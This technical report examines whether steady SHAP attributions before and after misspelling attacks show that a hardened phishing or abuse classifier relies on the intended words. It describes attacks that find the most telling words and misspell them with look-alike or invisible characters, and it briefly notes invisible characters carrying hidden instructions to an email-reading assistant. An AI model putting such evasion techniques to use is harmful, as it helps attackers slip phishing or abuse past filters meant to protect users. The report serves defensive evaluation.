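# Using SHAP attributions before and after a spelling attack to test whether a robust text classifier relies on the intended words

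## Text classifiers, spelling attacks and the claim to be tested

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories. Email providers use classifiers to detect phishing, which is mail that impersonates a trusted sender to steal passwords or money, and social networks use them to find abuse. People who want to get past such a filter often misspell the words most likely to give them away. A reader easily recognizes "acc0unt" as "account", but the classifier may not. Developers have responded with hardened classifiers, which they train or equip to keep giving the right label when words are misspelled.

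A classifier hardened against spelling attacks may succeed because it still recognises the words that matter or for some other reason, and its accuracy alone does not show which. Developers often investigate this with SHAP, a method that gives each piece of a text a number, its SHAP value, for its share in a prediction. Such numbers are called attributions, whatever method produces them. The developer computes the values on a clean text and again on a misspelled copy. If the prediction is attributed to the same sensible words both times, the developer takes this as a sign that the classifier is robust for the right reason. That inference depends on four premises, each of which can fail while the others hold.

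### From an email to a label

*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) describes a typical phishing filter. The filter is built around DistilBERT, a fairly small neural network (about 66 million parameters) already trained on general text. Sajad U P trained DistilBERT further on part of a public collection of about 18,650 emails, each labelled "phishing" or "legitimate".

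The filter first splits an email into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is either a whole word or a fragment of one, called a subword. The filter keeps only the first 256 tokens, so an email that splits into more fragments than usual may lose its ending.

The network then replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The lists pass through a stack of layers that make each token's numbers depend on all the other tokens, so the same word can count for more in one email than in another. The network produces two raw scores, *a* for phishing and *b* for legitimate. The standard softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of phishing is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

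The filter assigns whichever label has the higher probability, so emails with phishing scores of 0.99 and 0.51 both count as phishing. In one of Sajad U P's examples, the filter wrongly labelled a genuine security alert as phishing at 0.59. The score can therefore change a lot while the label stays the same. This matters for the SHAP check because SHAP divides up the score, whereas the developer wants to explain prediction robustness, which depends on whether the label stays correct.

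### What a misspelling does to the tokens

DistilBERT splits words with WordPiece, an algorithm that Google developed for BERT, the larger network from which DistilBERT derives. Hugging Face's tutorial *WordPiece tokenization* describes the procedure. Starting at the front of a word, the tokenizer takes the longest matching piece in its vocabulary, cuts there, and repeats this on what remains. With a toy vocabulary that contains "hug" and a continuation piece "s", the word "hugs" becomes "hug" and "s". If nothing in the vocabulary fits at some point, the tokenizer replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token.

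A common word usually has its own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. In Sajad U P's SHAP results for a clean email, "account" appears as a single token. When the "o" is changed to a zero, the tokenizer can no longer match the whole word, and the results for the altered email list a token "acc", which can only be the front of "acc0unt". The remaining characters must have gone into at least one other token, but none of those is among the ten that Sajad U P lists. The embedding of "acc" has no built-in connection with the embedding of "account", so the network must have learned any connection from examples in which the fragments appeared together.

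Published token splits exist for most of the usual kinds of spelling change. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the two versions of "development" in the table below, *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) gives "bosfon", and *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, gives "doctro". The last row shows a trick that Microsoft (2026) found in a real phishing campaign, with a split that Microsoft gives as one possibility. The tokenizers differ from row to row, and another tokenizer might split the same word in a different place.

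| Kind of change | Clean word | Altered word | Tokens after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | development | develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |
| Deletion | development | develoment | de, vel, oment |
| Substitution | boston | bosfon | bo, sf, on |
| Swap of neighbours | doctor | doctro | doc, tro |
| Look-alike character | account | acc0unt | acc, and at least one more |
| Added space or invisible character | funding | "fun" and "ding" with an invisible character between them | fun, the invisible character, ding |

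*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) adds a more drastic kind of misspelling, which keeps the first and last letters in place and shuffles the rest, so that "absolute" becomes "alusobte". People read even these words with high accuracy. The survey also separates intentional from unintentional misspellings, but they cannot be distinguished by spelling alone, since a typo and an attempt at evasion can produce the same string.

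*TokSuite* reports that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise, because one wrong character turns a familiar token into an unfamiliar combination, while tokenizers with smaller units split the clean and damaged words more similarly. A misspelling changes the number of tokens as well as the letters. To separate these effects, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) compares the typo "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg", with the correctly spelled "young" split into "y" and "oung". Any remaining difference in how the models process the two inputs must come from something other than the token count. A before-and-after SHAP comparison has no such control, and it compares one number for "account" with several for the pieces of "acc0unt".

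### Chance errors and searched attacks

Sajad U P tested the phishing filter with random spelling noise, using a program that deleted, replaced or inserted characters at random until it had corrupted a set share of the text. In a searched attack, by contrast, the attacker chooses changes for their effect on the classifier.

The effect of a typo can depend heavily on which word it changes. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested BERT on classifying sentences as favourable or unfavourable. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean text, 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word, and 69.0% with one typo in the most informative word. A word counted as informative if its gradient was large, meaning that the classifier's error responded strongly to a small change in the word's embedding. A typo in the least informative word lowered accuracy only to 91.7%. With seven or more typos per sentence, however, random typos did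 more damage than targeted ones. Ranking words by gradient is therefore a quick way to find a harmful typo, but it may miss the worst one, so accuracy under this attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under a better search.

An attacker does not need access to the network's internals. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, attacked two older-generation hate-speech filters using only the scores they returned. They deleted each word of a post in turn, asked one of the filters for a new score, and took the difference as that word's toxicity. Then they misspelled the word with the largest difference, or put look-alike letters or invisible spaces into it. The difference is a crude attribution, so this kind of attacker ranks words much as a developer using SHAP does.

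Random noise does not target important words. If each character has a one-in-ten chance of damage, the seven-letter word "account" stays intact about 48% of the time. SHAP values may therefore stay steady under random noise partly because some important words were not altered.

Two measures summarise how a classifier fares. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that still get the correct label after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of texts with a correct label beforehand that get a wrong one afterwards. If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the two are linked:

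attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy)

On that assumption, the single targeted typo in *Adv-BERT* has a success rate of about 26%, and the single random typo about 7%. Definitions vary between papers, so their figures may not be comparable. For instance, Kahu and Ahuja count the posts that leave the "toxic" category as a share of the whole dataset, and one version of their measure also includes posts for which the filter returned no score.

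Both measures make sense only when the attacked texts are altered versions of the clean ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) shows why this matters. It compares a DistilBERT filter with a much simpler one that weighs word frequencies. On ordinary test emails, DistilBERT scored 99.04% and the simpler filter 98.59%. On 275 emails that attack programs had altered, some by replacing words and some by changing characters, they scored 63.64% and 64.00%. Since 163 of the 275 were phishing, a filter that labelled every email as phishing would have scored 59%. Most of DistilBERT's errors were false alarms, as it flagged 85 of the 112 legitimate emails.

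The drop of some 35 percentage points combines the effect of the attack with the effect of unfamiliar mail, because the altered emails came from a different collection than the ordinary ones. Other researchers had published the altered emails in 2023, so the attack was not tailored to the weaknesses of these two filters.

### Two ways to harden a classifier

Developers mostly harden a classifier during training, and this report focuses on two methods. With noisy training text, the developer randomly misspells part of the training data so that the classifier learns to label misspelled text correctly as well as clean text. With adversarial training on embeddings, the developer finds the small shift in a text's embeddings that would most increase the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to give the right label despite that shift.

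Sajad U P combined noisy text with shifts in the embeddings, and the resulting filter lost little accuracy under random noise that nearly halved the accuracy of the unhardened version. Noisy text changes the characters before the tokenizer runs, so the network receives real fragments such as "acc". A shift in the embeddings comes after tokenization and never changes how a word is split. Some developers leave the classifier alone and repair the spelling first. *BitAbuse* (2025) provides a dataset of phishing text with look-alike characters and tests five methods of repair.

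### The argument from steady attributions

The idea that attributions can explain robustness predates the current hardened filters. *CATBERT* (2020) presents an email asking for an urgent bank transfer and a copy in which the researchers changed some words, removed others and wrote "P@yment" for "Payment". Their classifier caught both. They examined its prediction with LIME, another attribution method, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one text, and concluded that the classifier had caught the altered copy "by identifying relevant tokens". Sajad U P argues more generally that the more consistent the attributions are between the original and altered text, the more strongly they suggest that the model "relies on semantically meaningful indicators rather than fragile surface-form cues".

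Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A token's SHAP value shows how much the classifier uses that token.
2. The tokens with the highest values are the intended words, that is, the words that the designers or human annotators regard as proper evidence for the label.
3. The values stay where they were when words are misspelled.
4. Values that stay put explain why the predictions do.

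Therefore the classifier withstands misspelling because it goes on using the intended words.

A developer can use a table of SHAP values to check two of these claims, that the top tokens are the intended words and that the values change little after the attack. Both checks require a list of intended words and some way of matching "account" with the pieces of "acc0unt". A filter can work tolerably well even when its top tokens are not the intended words. Kahu and Ahuja ranked words by deletion for two hate-speech filters, and only one filter's ranking agreed with their own sense of which words were toxic.

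A table of SHAP values cannot show that those values track what the classifier uses, because that is a claim about the method that produced the table. It is even harder to infer from steady values why the predictions stayed steady. For example, two filters could both give the right label to an email containing "acc0unt". One has learned to treat the fragments of the misspelled word as "account", while the other gets no meaning from them but finds enough evidence in the threat and the thirty-minute deadline elsewhere in the email. In both filters, most of the credit could stay on the unaltered words. Only the first has handled the misspelling, and the second may fail as soon as the attacker misspells the deadline too.

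Ahmed and Pourmoafi also computed SHAP values for their phishing filters, but they treat the values as "supporting diagnostic evidence rather than proof of causal model reasoning".

### What depends on the answer

The email campaign that Microsoft describes shows why an operator would want to know the cause of a filter's success. From February 9, 2026, the senders placed an invisible character inside words such as "funding", and Microsoft counted about 2.37 million messages on the busiest day. Layers of protection that did not depend on detecting the character flagged over 99% of the mail. Some of those layers rate the sender or the links and ignore the wording, so the success of the whole system does not show that its text classifier recognised "funding". The senders largely stopped using the character in mid-May but continued the campaign. A filter that still recognises the altered word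 has some chance of catching the next variation, but one that succeeded for an unrelated reason may fail when that reason no longer applies.

Abuse filters face the same adversary, and a filter that relies on the wrong words will also block harmless posts. Text classifiers also screen what reaches AI assistants, including users' requests for dangerous help and instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft notes that invisible characters of the same family can carry hidden instructions to an assistant that reads email. An operator who has tested such a filter on random typos and found the SHAP values steady still needs to know whether they will stay steady when an attacker chooses the misspellings.

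## How SHAP divides a prediction among the tokens

Suppose a phishing filter gives the phrase "verify your account" a phishing probability of 0.95, and a developer wants to know how much of that comes from the word "account". The developer could delete the word and see how far the score falls, which is how Kahu and Ahuja ranked words for their attack. But the result depends on the rest of the text, since "account" may affect the score a lot next to "verify" and very little by itself. SHAP therefore measures a token's effect alongside many different combinations of the other tokens and averages the results. Lloyd Shapley devised the averaging rule in the early 1950s as part of game theory, to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another.

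### Averaging over orders of arrival

The Shapley calculation starts with a text in which a placeholder replaces every token. It restores the tokens one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the filter's score, then repeats this for every other possible order. A token's Shapley value is its average credit across all the orders.

For "verify your account", the calculation needs a score for each of the eight combinations of visible words. The scores below are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, and each word counts as one token.

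| Visible words | Phishing probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| verify | 0.30 |
| your | 0.20 |
| account | 0.30 |
| verify, your | 0.40 |
| verify, account | 0.60 |
| your, account | 0.50 |
| verify, your, account | 0.95 |

Three words can be added in six orders. In the order written, "verify" raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, "your" raises it to 0.40 and "account" raises it to 0.95, so their credits for this order are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.55.

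| Order of arrival | Credit for "verify" | Credit for "your" | Credit for "account" |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify, your, account | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| verify, account, your | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| your, verify, account | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| your, account, verify | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| account, verify, your | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| account, your, verify | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.30** | **0.20** | **0.35** |

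The credit for "account" ranges from 0.20 when the word is added first to 0.55 when it completes the phrase. Its Shapley value of 0.35 does not equal its credit in any order.

Some orders repeat the same comparison. Whenever "account" comes last, for instance, its credit is 0.55, whichever of the other two words came first. The usual formula therefore adds up the distinct comparisons and weights each by how often it occurs. For a text of *n* tokens, let *v*(*S*) be the classifier's output when only the tokens in the set *S* are visible. The Shapley value of token *i* is

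φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other tokens, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of tokens in *S*. All *n* tokens can be ordered in *n*! ways. Those in *S* can come before *i* in |*S*|! ways, and the rest can follow it in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways. For "account", the weight is one third when no other word is visible, one sixth when only "verify" or only "your" is visible, and one third when both are. This gives 0.20/3 + 0.30/6 + 0.30/6 + 0.55/3 = 0.35, as before.

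### The properties that single out this average

Shapley did not pick the rule for convenience. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, list four properties that only the Shapley value combines:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the output for the full input minus the output for the fully masked input.
- **Symmetry:** two tokens that have the same effect in every combination receive the same value.
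- **Dummy:** a token that never changes the output receives zero.
- **Linearity:** if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its values are the sums of theirs.

Researchers had already used Shapley values to explain predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which is short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". They showed that six existing attribution methods, LIME among them, all describe a prediction in the same form:

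*g* = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + φ₂*z*₂ + … + φ*ₙzₙ*

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is a starting value. The methods differ in how they choose the φs. Lundberg and Lee used a 1985 theorem about games to prove that only the Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. Local accuracy requires the values and the starting value to add up to the model's actual output. Missingness requires a feature absent from the original input to receive zero. Consistency requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

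Consistency concerns two models given the same input, so it applies when a developer compares a hardened filter with an unhardened one on the same email. The before-and-after check compares one filter's SHAP values on two different texts, and none of these properties determines how the values should change from one text to the other.

By local accuracy, the SHAP values add up to the filter's score for the email minus its score when every word is masked. In the example, the three values add up to 0.85, which is 0.95 minus the 0.10 that the filter gives when it sees no words. If a hardened filter gives a misspelled email nearly the same score as the clean one, and the fully masked versions also score about the same, then the two sets of SHAP values must have nearly the same total, whatever the filter did with the misspelled word. A steady total is therefore no evidence about why the filter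 is robust, and only the division of the total among the tokens can be informative.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two small problems. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with a fever or a cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives each a value of 1, although removing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. The study therefore supports the view that SHAP matches people's sense of fair division in simple cases, but it does not show that SHAP identifies what a large network uses.

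### What replaces a masked token

A text classifier cannot read a text with missing tokens, so they have to be replaced with something. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set of visible features as the average output over inputs that share those features. For text, this means, in principle, replacing the missing tokens in many plausible ways and averaging the scores.

The Python library, also called SHAP, uses a simpler method for text. According to its documentation, its text masker replaces each hidden token with a placeholder, either the tokenizer's mask token or, if there is none, an ellipsis. It produces one masked text for each combination of hidden tokens and does not average over a background dataset. The results are still Shapley values, but they divide up the classifier's response to placeholders, and critics object that such texts are unlike anything the classifier normally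 reads.

The choice of placeholder can greatly change how important the masked words seem. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial that explains a DistilBERT classifier of film reviews, masks "like" and "this" in the sentence "I like this movie." The classifier assigns the full sentence a probability of about 0.99 of being positive. That probability falls to about 0.65 when a mask token replaces each of the two words, but stays at about 0.99 when a single ellipsis replaces both.

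The starting value also varies from text to text. In the same tutorial, one fully masked review has a positive probability of 0.437 and another has 0.461, probably because the reviews have different numbers of tokens and so leave different numbers of placeholders. A misspelling that splits "account" into several tokens can change the starting value in the same way, regardless of how the model interprets the word.

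### Grouping the tokens in a tree

The number of combinations doubles with every added token. Three tokens have 8 combinations, twenty have about a million, and the 256 tokens that Sajad U P's filter accepts have about 10⁷⁷. For text, the library therefore defaults to a faster method called Partition SHAP. The ferret toolkit for explaining text classifiers also runs Partition SHAP when a user asks for SHAP.

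Partition SHAP arranges the tokens in a tree by splitting the text into two stretches, splitting each of those in two, and continuing down to single tokens. When it works out the credit inside one stretch, it shows or hides each neighbouring stretch as a whole, which rules out most combinations of shown and hidden tokens. According to SHAP's documentation, the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens for a balanced tree, while an exact calculation over all combinations takes exponential time.

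The documentation calls the results Owen values, after Guillermo Owen, who proposed them in 1977. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that an Owen value is a Shapley value that counts only the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. The survey uses the name "Winter value" when groups contain smaller groups, as in a tree, and the SHAP notebook *Simple California Demo 2.0* labels Partition SHAP's output "binary Winter values".

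Restricting the orders changes the attributions. If the tree groups "verify" with "your", "account" cannot come between them, which rules out two of the six orders. The average over the other four is 0.2875 for "verify", 0.1875 for "your" and 0.375 for "account". If the tree groups "your" with "account" instead, the values are 0.325, 0.1875 and 0.3375. The total is 0.85 in both cases, but changing only the tree shrinks the lead of "account" over "verify" from 0.0875 to 0.0125. The tree would make no difference for a linear model, in which each word adds a fixed amount regardless of the other words.

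Grouping helps when a word consists of several tokens. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026), which applies Owen values to networks of events, shows that the values within a group add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single player. In the example, "verify" and "your" together receive 0.475. Adding the pair as a block raises the score by 0.30 when "account" is hidden and by 0.65 when it is visible, and the average of these increases is also 0.475. If the tree keeps the fragments of "acc0unt" in one group, a developer can add their values to get a credit for the whole word.

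However, the tree's groups do not always end at word boundaries. In the film-review tutorial, one group is "I love sci" and the next is "-fi and", so the tree splits "sci-fi" in two. Another library, shapiq, avoids this in its sentiment example by treating each whole word as a player. A table of "SHAP values" may therefore cover words or tokens, and the reader needs to know which before comparing a clean word with its misspelled version.

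Research on images suggests how much the grouping can matter. Zhou and colleagues argue that common ways of grouping pixels make attributions less precise by breaking up objects or merging unrelated regions. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) built trees that follow a picture's colours and outlines and compared them with the SHAP library's rectangular grid. Twenty people ranked four kinds of explanation by how well each helped them understand a classifier's prediction, putting the picture-based tree first in 51% of cases and the grid first in 6%. The study measured which explanation people found helpful, so it does not establish which was more accurate.

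### The evaluation budget

Even if the number of classifier runs grows only quadratically with the number of tokens, a long email needs too many. Splitting a stretch in two takes two runs, one with only the first half added to the visible text and one with only the second. Each half must then be examined both with and without the other, so one split leads to four more examinations. Rashid and colleagues set out this pattern, which gives (2/3)(*n*² − 1) runs for a balanced tree over *n* tokens, plus one run for the fully masked text and one for the full text. Excluding those two, the total is 170 runs for 16 tokens, 682 for 32 and 43,690 for 256.

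SHAP therefore limits the number of model runs per text. The default is 500 in an older version of *_partition.py*, the file that contains the algorithm. The program uses two runs on the fully masked and full texts. It then repeatedly splits whichever stretch has the largest effect on the output, after weighting each effect by its share in the average. When the runs are used up, the program passes each unsplit stretch's credit down the tree in proportion to the number of tokens on each branch, so every token in that stretch gets an equal share.

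With "verify" and "your" in one group, a limit of four runs lets the program separate "account" from the other two words, but not those two from each other. Each then receives half of 0.475, or 0.2375, so "your" looks as important as "verify". A limit of six lets the program split the pair when "account" is visible but not when it is hidden, which gives values of 0.2625 and 0.2125. The full calculation takes eight runs.

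The library also has a faster setting, which measures the effect of each stretch only when everything outside it is visible. This counts the joint effect of two neighbouring stretches twice, so the program subtracts the excess in equal shares from the tokens involved. SHAP's *text plot* page, which demonstrates the library's display for text, uses this setting. The table shows the values each method gives for the same phrase and filter.

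| Method | verify | your | account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six orders (Shapley values) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Tree grouping "verify your", no limit | 0.2875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| Tree grouping "your account", no limit | 0.325 | 0.1875 | 0.3375 |
| Tree grouping "verify your", six runs | 0.2625 | 0.2125 | 0.375 |
| Tree grouping "verify your", four runs | 0.2375 | 0.2375 | 0.375 |
| Tree grouping "verify your", quicker setting | 0.258 | 0.158 | 0.433 |

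The default limit of 500 runs is too low to separate all the tokens in a long email. A binary tree over 256 tokens has 255 groups to split, and splitting each one once, at two runs per split, would take 510 runs. After the first two runs, 498 remain, enough for 249 splits, so at least six groups stay whole. Usually more do, because the program often splits an influential group several times in different contexts.

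Dividing a passage's value equally among its tokens can have a large effect on individual words. In one review on the text plot page, the passage with the largest positive value has 82 tokens and a total of 1.306, or only 0.016 per token. In a list of top tokens ranked by absolute value, the single token "far", at −0.026, would rank above all 82.

Rashid and colleagues also tested the effect of a limited budget with an artificial linear model, for which they knew the correct attribution of every pixel. With no limit on runs, the choice of tree does not affect a linear model's attributions, so any difference between trees must come from the budget. At limits of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs, the picture-based tree gave better results than the grid.

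SHAP's *Partition explainer* notes that the method often leaves credit on groups and argues that this works well for text, where it makes sense to credit a continuous passage. That is reasonable for someone who wants to see which part of a review made it positive, but less suitable for a developer who wants to know whether "account" kept its credit after a misspelling. The misspelling changes the number of tokens, which can change the tree, and it can also change the order in which the program splits the groups. The value of an unaltered word may then change even though the classifier treats that word as before. A developer can test for this by raising the limit and checking whether the values settle.

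### Probability or log-odds

SHAP can divide up any number that a classifier produces. For a phishing filter, the two obvious choices are the probability *p* that the email is phishing and the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are zero when *p* is 0.5 and have no upper or lower limit. For the two-label filter described earlier, the log-odds equal the raw phishing score minus the raw legitimate score. SHAP's wrapper for Hugging Face classifiers uses probabilities unless the user asks for log-odds.

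A rise in probability from 50% to 60% adds ten percentage points but only 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 98% to 99.99% adds about two points and 5.3 to the log-odds. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* explains that log-odds correspond to evidence, and it takes far more evidence to become almost certain than to move a little way from even odds.

The choice between log-odds and probability can change which feature ranks highest. The same page describes a toy model in which one feature often adds 1 to the log-odds, while another rarely adds 100. For an input that has neither effect, the first feature's value is −0.51 in log-odds and the second's is −6.00. In probability, the values are −0.113 and −0.027, which reverses the order. The rare feature is much less important on the probability scale because an extra 100 in log-odds cannot raise a probability above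 1.

A similar change appears in the film-review tutorial, which explains one real review on both scales. In probability, the phrase "it is to good" (part of an analogy that continues "TV sci-fi as Babylon 5 is to Star Trek") receives 0.102 in total, while a later "good" receives 0.268. In log-odds, the phrase receives 1.448 and the later "good" 1.422. Local accuracy holds on either scale, although the tutorial recommends log-odds on the ground that they make the values add up correctly. Apart from rounding, its probability values for this review add up to the difference between the starting value of 0.437 and the final 0.924.

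Switching to log-odds matters less in the "verify your account" example. The values become 1.80, 1.33 and 2.01, so the words keep the same ranking and roughly the same proportions.

Log-odds make it easier to see when a misspelling has weakened a hardened filter's prediction. If a misspelling lowers the phishing probability from 0.999 to 0.98, the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 3.9. The label stays the same, but the filter has lost much of the margin that protected it from the next misspelling. SHAP values computed on the probability scale could look almost stable, because their total hardly changes.

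### LIME and integrated gradients

Experiments on attribution stability often use two other methods alongside SHAP. One is LIME, which also hides parts of the text and runs the classifier on the altered copies. It then fits the linear model mentioned earlier, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as attributions. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weights are rules of thumb, so its attributions need not add up to the classifier's output. They also derived the weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values, and they call this method Kernel SHAP.

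Integrated gradients works on the embeddings and needs access to the network's internals. It starts from a neutral baseline, such as all-zero embeddings, and moves in small steps towards the embeddings of the actual text. At each step it records the gradient of the output with respect to each token's embedding. A token's attribution is its average gradient multiplied by the total change in its embedding. As with SHAP, the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output, apart from small errors because the number of steps is finite. But integrated gradients follows a single path on which all the tokens appear gradually and together, while SHAP averages over many combinations in which each token is either fully present or masked. The two methods can therefore rank the same words differently even when both are computed correctly.

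## Whether a SHAP value shows what the classifier uses

The argument's first premise is that a token's SHAP value shows how much the classifier uses that token. Researchers call an attribution faithful if it accurately reflects what the classifier computes. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how sensible the attribution looks to people. If a phishing filter relies on a stray signature line, a faithful attribution credits that line, even if the result looks odd.

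A developer who says that a filter "uses" the word "account" may mean that the score would fall without the word, that the label would change without it, or that the filter has learned to treat the word as a sign of phishing. SHAP measures only how much the score changes on average when the word replaces a placeholder. A SHAP value therefore shows what the filter uses only to the extent that this average matches what the developer means.

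### Misspelling the words that SHAP ranks highest

If SHAP finds the words a classifier uses, misspelling those words should do more damage than misspelling others. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) made this comparison on Polish text in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*. They trained three networks (PolBERT, HerBERT and a Polish RoBERTa) to detect abusive contract clauses, detect cyberbullying and rate reviews. They ranked the words of each test text with six attribution methods and altered one to ten of the top words. Most of their ten kinds of alteration were spelling changes, such as wrong keys, look-alike characters, missing letters and added spaces.

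The table shows the share of correct predictions that became wrong after keyboard errors in the top ten words, averaged over the test sets. Attention rollout traces the weights the network uses to mix information between tokens, and its gradient version also accounts for how strongly the output responds to those weights. SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input.

| Method that ranked the words | PolBERT | HerBERT | RoBERTa |
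|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.8% | 16.3% | 24.9% |
| Attention gradient rollout | 23.0% | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 14.9% | 12.6% | 21.9% |
| Attention rollout | 17.1% | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 8.7% | 13.2% |
| Plain gradient | 10.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that SHAP had the highest success rate, but in their figures attention gradient rollout had a higher rate on PolBERT. Averaged over all 14 usable pairs of classifier and test set, their published rates are effectively level for SHAP (10.8%) and attention gradient rollout (10.6%), followed by integrated gradients (8.9%) and the two simplest gradient methods (about 6%). SHAP did better than the simplest methods, which did about as well as choosing words at random, so its ranking does contain information about which words matter.

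The spelling attack gives weaker evidence about how much each word matters. RoBERTa kept about three quarters of its correct labels even with the top ten words misspelled, either because it still recognised them or because the rest of the text contained enough evidence. A misspelled word also differs from a missing one, since its fragments can themselves raise or lower the score.

SHAP rankings from one model also helped attack others. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used RoBERTa's SHAP values to choose which words to misspell for larger language models. Misspelling those words with look-alike characters overturned 36.8% of Mistral 7B's correct cyberbullying labels. An attacker can evidently use a ranking to find damaging words even if it doesn't describe the attacked model's own computation, perhaps because some words matter to any model that does the task. The researchers warn that attributions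 "may not faithfully reflect the model's internal reasoning processes".

### Texts full of placeholders

SHAP's averages depend heavily on texts that no one would write. The full Shapley calculation gives the same total weight to each possible number of other visible tokens, from none to all. For a token in a 100-token email, only 10% of the weight falls on comparisons in which at least 90 of the other 99 tokens are visible. Partition SHAP, run to completion on a balanced tree, gives half of the weight to comparisons that hide the entire half of the email that doesn't contain the token.

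BERT-family networks are originally trained largely to predict hidden words, so they have already processed inputs containing the mask token. But that training replaces only about one token in eight with the mask token, and the later training on labelled emails normally contains no masks. The filter has therefore not been trained to score an email in which half the tokens are masked.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why this matters with a simple case in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose a developer trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative. Masking any of these words produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The score for this input therefore depends largely on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights. If two training runs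 both give "good" a score of 0.95 but give the mask token 0.30 and 0.70, the SHAP value of "good" is 0.65 in one run and 0.25 in the other, although both networks learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues reject a stronger version of the objection, that nobody can tell whether a score fell because information was removed or because the input became unusual. They reply that the cause is clear for one trained model, because replacing the tokens changed the output. SHAP values are accurate in this sense, but people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's response to placeholders partly reflects other things.

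Hase and colleagues tested which ways of replacing tokens reduce a classifier's accuracy least. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy. The loss was relatively small when they used the mask token or blocked the network's attention to the removed tokens. For BERT on film reviews, replacing embeddings with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token.

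Filling the gaps with plausible words and averaging the predictions was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. This is a difficulty for SHAP, because that procedure comes closest to Lundberg and Lee's original definition. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange a text looks to the classifier. A plausible replacement word can introduce misleading evidence, which would lower accuracy even if the text looked ordinary.

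Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity* (first released as *Faithful to Whom?*), ranked tokens with integrated gradients and replaced them with the "unknown" token one at a time, starting from the top, until the label changed. For the film-review excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words", the classifier's confidence that it was positive fell from 99.1% to 71.7% as "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" were replaced, then rose to 94.8% when only "words" remained. If a text of only "unknown" tokens scored about as high, SHAP would have only a few percentage points to divide among all the words.

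Masking words can affect similar classifiers very differently. On a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, BERT and RoBERTa had almost equal F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 90.3 and 90.7. Yet RoBERTa's label stayed the same throughout the masking for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments in the validation set were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa's stability may therefore be a strength, and Crothers and colleagues advise against using such masking scores to decide which of two models is easier to interpret.

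Their warning matters for hardened filters because hardening can change how a filter responds to masked tokens. When the researchers trained BERT on texts altered by a character-level attack, its masking score on clean comments from one dataset rose from 10.3 to 80.5, where a higher score means that masking fewer tokens was enough to change the label. On film reviews, the score rose only from 49.1 to 49.9. A difference between the SHAP values of a hardened and an unhardened filter may therefore partly reflect a changed response to masking. Comparing one filter's SHAP values before and after a misspelling avoids this problem, though the two texts may still contain different numbers of masked tokens.

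### Training on masked text

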